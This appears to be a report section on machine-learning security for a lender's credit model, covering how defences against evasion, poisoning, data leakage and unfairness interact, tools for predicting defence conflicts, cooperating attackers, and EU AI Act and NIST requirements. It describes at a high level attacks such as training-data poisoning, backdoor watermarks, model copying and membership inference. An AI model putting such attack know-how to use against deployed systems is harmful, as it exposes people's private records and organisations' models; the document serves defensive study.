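| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Leakage | Unfairness |
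|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Better: Huang and colleagues | Mixed: Duddu and colleagues | Worse: Li and colleagues | Mixed: Rivas and Frank |
| Removing outliers | Better: Duddu and colleagues | Mixed: Jagielski and colleagues | Worse: Duddu and colleagues | Worse: Duddu and colleagues |
| Differential privacy | Mixed: Duddu and colleagues | Mixed: Waheed and colleagues | Better: Suleymanov and colleagues | Mixed: Suleymanov and colleagues |
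| Fairness constraints | Worse: *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* | Worse: Chang and colleagues | Mixed: Suleymanov and colleagues | Better: Chang and colleagues |
| Watermarking | Untested: Duddu and colleagues | Worse: Duddu and colleagues | Untested: Duddu and colleagues | Worse: Duddu and colleagues |

Removing outliers helps against evasion only if the filter also checks inputs at prediction time. It can increase leakage because a model retrained without its most exposed records memorises others instead. It can also make a model less fair, since a filter may treat a minority's records as outliers and delete them.

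Duddu and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether differential privacy helps models resist evasion. Private training can leave records closer to the decision boundary, where small changes flip predictions. It can also hide the gradient, so that a model only appears robust. But a 2023 study by Bu and Zhang found training settings that produced private models that were actually robust.

Fairness constraints improve the measure they enforce when there is no attack, though they may worsen another measure. Most watermarking schemes are a form of poisoning because they plant a backdoor for the owner's use, so they need a model that remains vulnerable to backdoors. The two untested entries reflect the literature as of 2023.

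### Which defences work together

A defence can also stop another defence from working. A simple rule for avoiding this is to use defences at different stages: before, during or after training. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, proposed a better rule called Def\Con. It predicts a conflict in either of two cases:

- The later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on.
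- The later defence overrides changes that the earlier one made.

For example, a lender might watermark its model by adding backdoor examples to the training data, then use adversarial training. Under the simple rule, the two defences are compatible because they act at different stages. Def\Con predicts a conflict because adversarial training suppresses the backdoor that serves as the watermark.

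The researchers compared the rules using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pairs that work and pairs that conflict. On eight combinations from earlier studies, Def\Con scored 90% and the simple rule 40%. On 30 new combinations that the researchers tested themselves, the scores were 86% and 36%. SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a blog page from the same research group, reports that Def\Con predicted seven of the eight and 27 of the 30 correctly.

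Def\Con requires no training runs, but it judges defences by kind, and two of the same kind can behave differently. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a tool that runs combinations of defences and measures the results. They started with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four were unsuitable because they had no official code or were built for tables of data, and six wouldn't run. They added 11 of the remaining 14 to the tool and ran about 700 combinations on CIFAR-10.

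Landseer found conflicts in three pairs that Def\Con had judged compatible:

- adversarial training and explanations
- adversarial training and fingerprinting, which identifies stolen models by their behaviour
- differential privacy and fingerprinting

Sharma and colleagues suggest that differences in the defences, datasets and measurements could explain the disagreement. Lukas and colleagues had also found a conflict between adversarial training and fingerprinting.

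The order of two defences within one stage can matter too. Sharma and colleagues applied an outlier filter and a watermark before adversarial training, and watermark detection changed by more than 5% when they swapped the order. This is probably because the filter can delete watermarked examples if it runs after the watermark is added.

These experiments provide little evidence about the lender's problem. Landseer's tests used one small network and one set of photographs, and none of the 15 pairs that Sharma and colleagues compared with earlier work included a fairness method. Duddu and colleagues showed that three defences can work together, but most of the evidence is about pairs.

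### Attackers who cooperate

Most of this research also assumes that each attacker works alone. In August 2026, SSG described a framework for predicting when one attack makes another easier.

In one kind of cooperation, one attacker poisons the training data and another attacks the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues' poisoning attack could work this way, because one person could add the mislabelled copies and another could run membership inference. The framework predicts that cooperation will help if the poison changes a factor that the second attack relies on, such as the number of rare records.

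In the other kind, both attackers target the finished model, and the first obtains something that the second needs. For example, the first attacker might copy the lender's model by querying it, and the second could use the copy to estimate what share of the training records came from group B.

The researchers tested five combinations that nobody had studied and reported that the framework predicted the results accurately. Copying a model helped attackers infer the make-up of its training data. Reconstructing training data also helped with this, and with inferring membership and hidden attributes. Poisoning did little to help attackers copy a model.

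SSG argues, by analogy with cybercrime markets, that real attackers will cooperate. Criminals in those markets already share resources and sell what they steal. Even without cooperation, one attacker could carry out both steps. A lender that tests each defence against a single attack may therefore underestimate its risk.

### What official texts require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, security measures must address threats including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article would apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

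Article 15 doesn't specify what to do when a defence against one threat increases another. Article 9, on risk management, obliges providers to consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact and to find an appropriate balance, but it doesn't specify which requirement should take priority.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge the conflict more directly in the 2025 NIST taxonomy, but leave organisations to decide which properties to prioritise. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and neither it nor the Act gives a procedure for testing combined defences.
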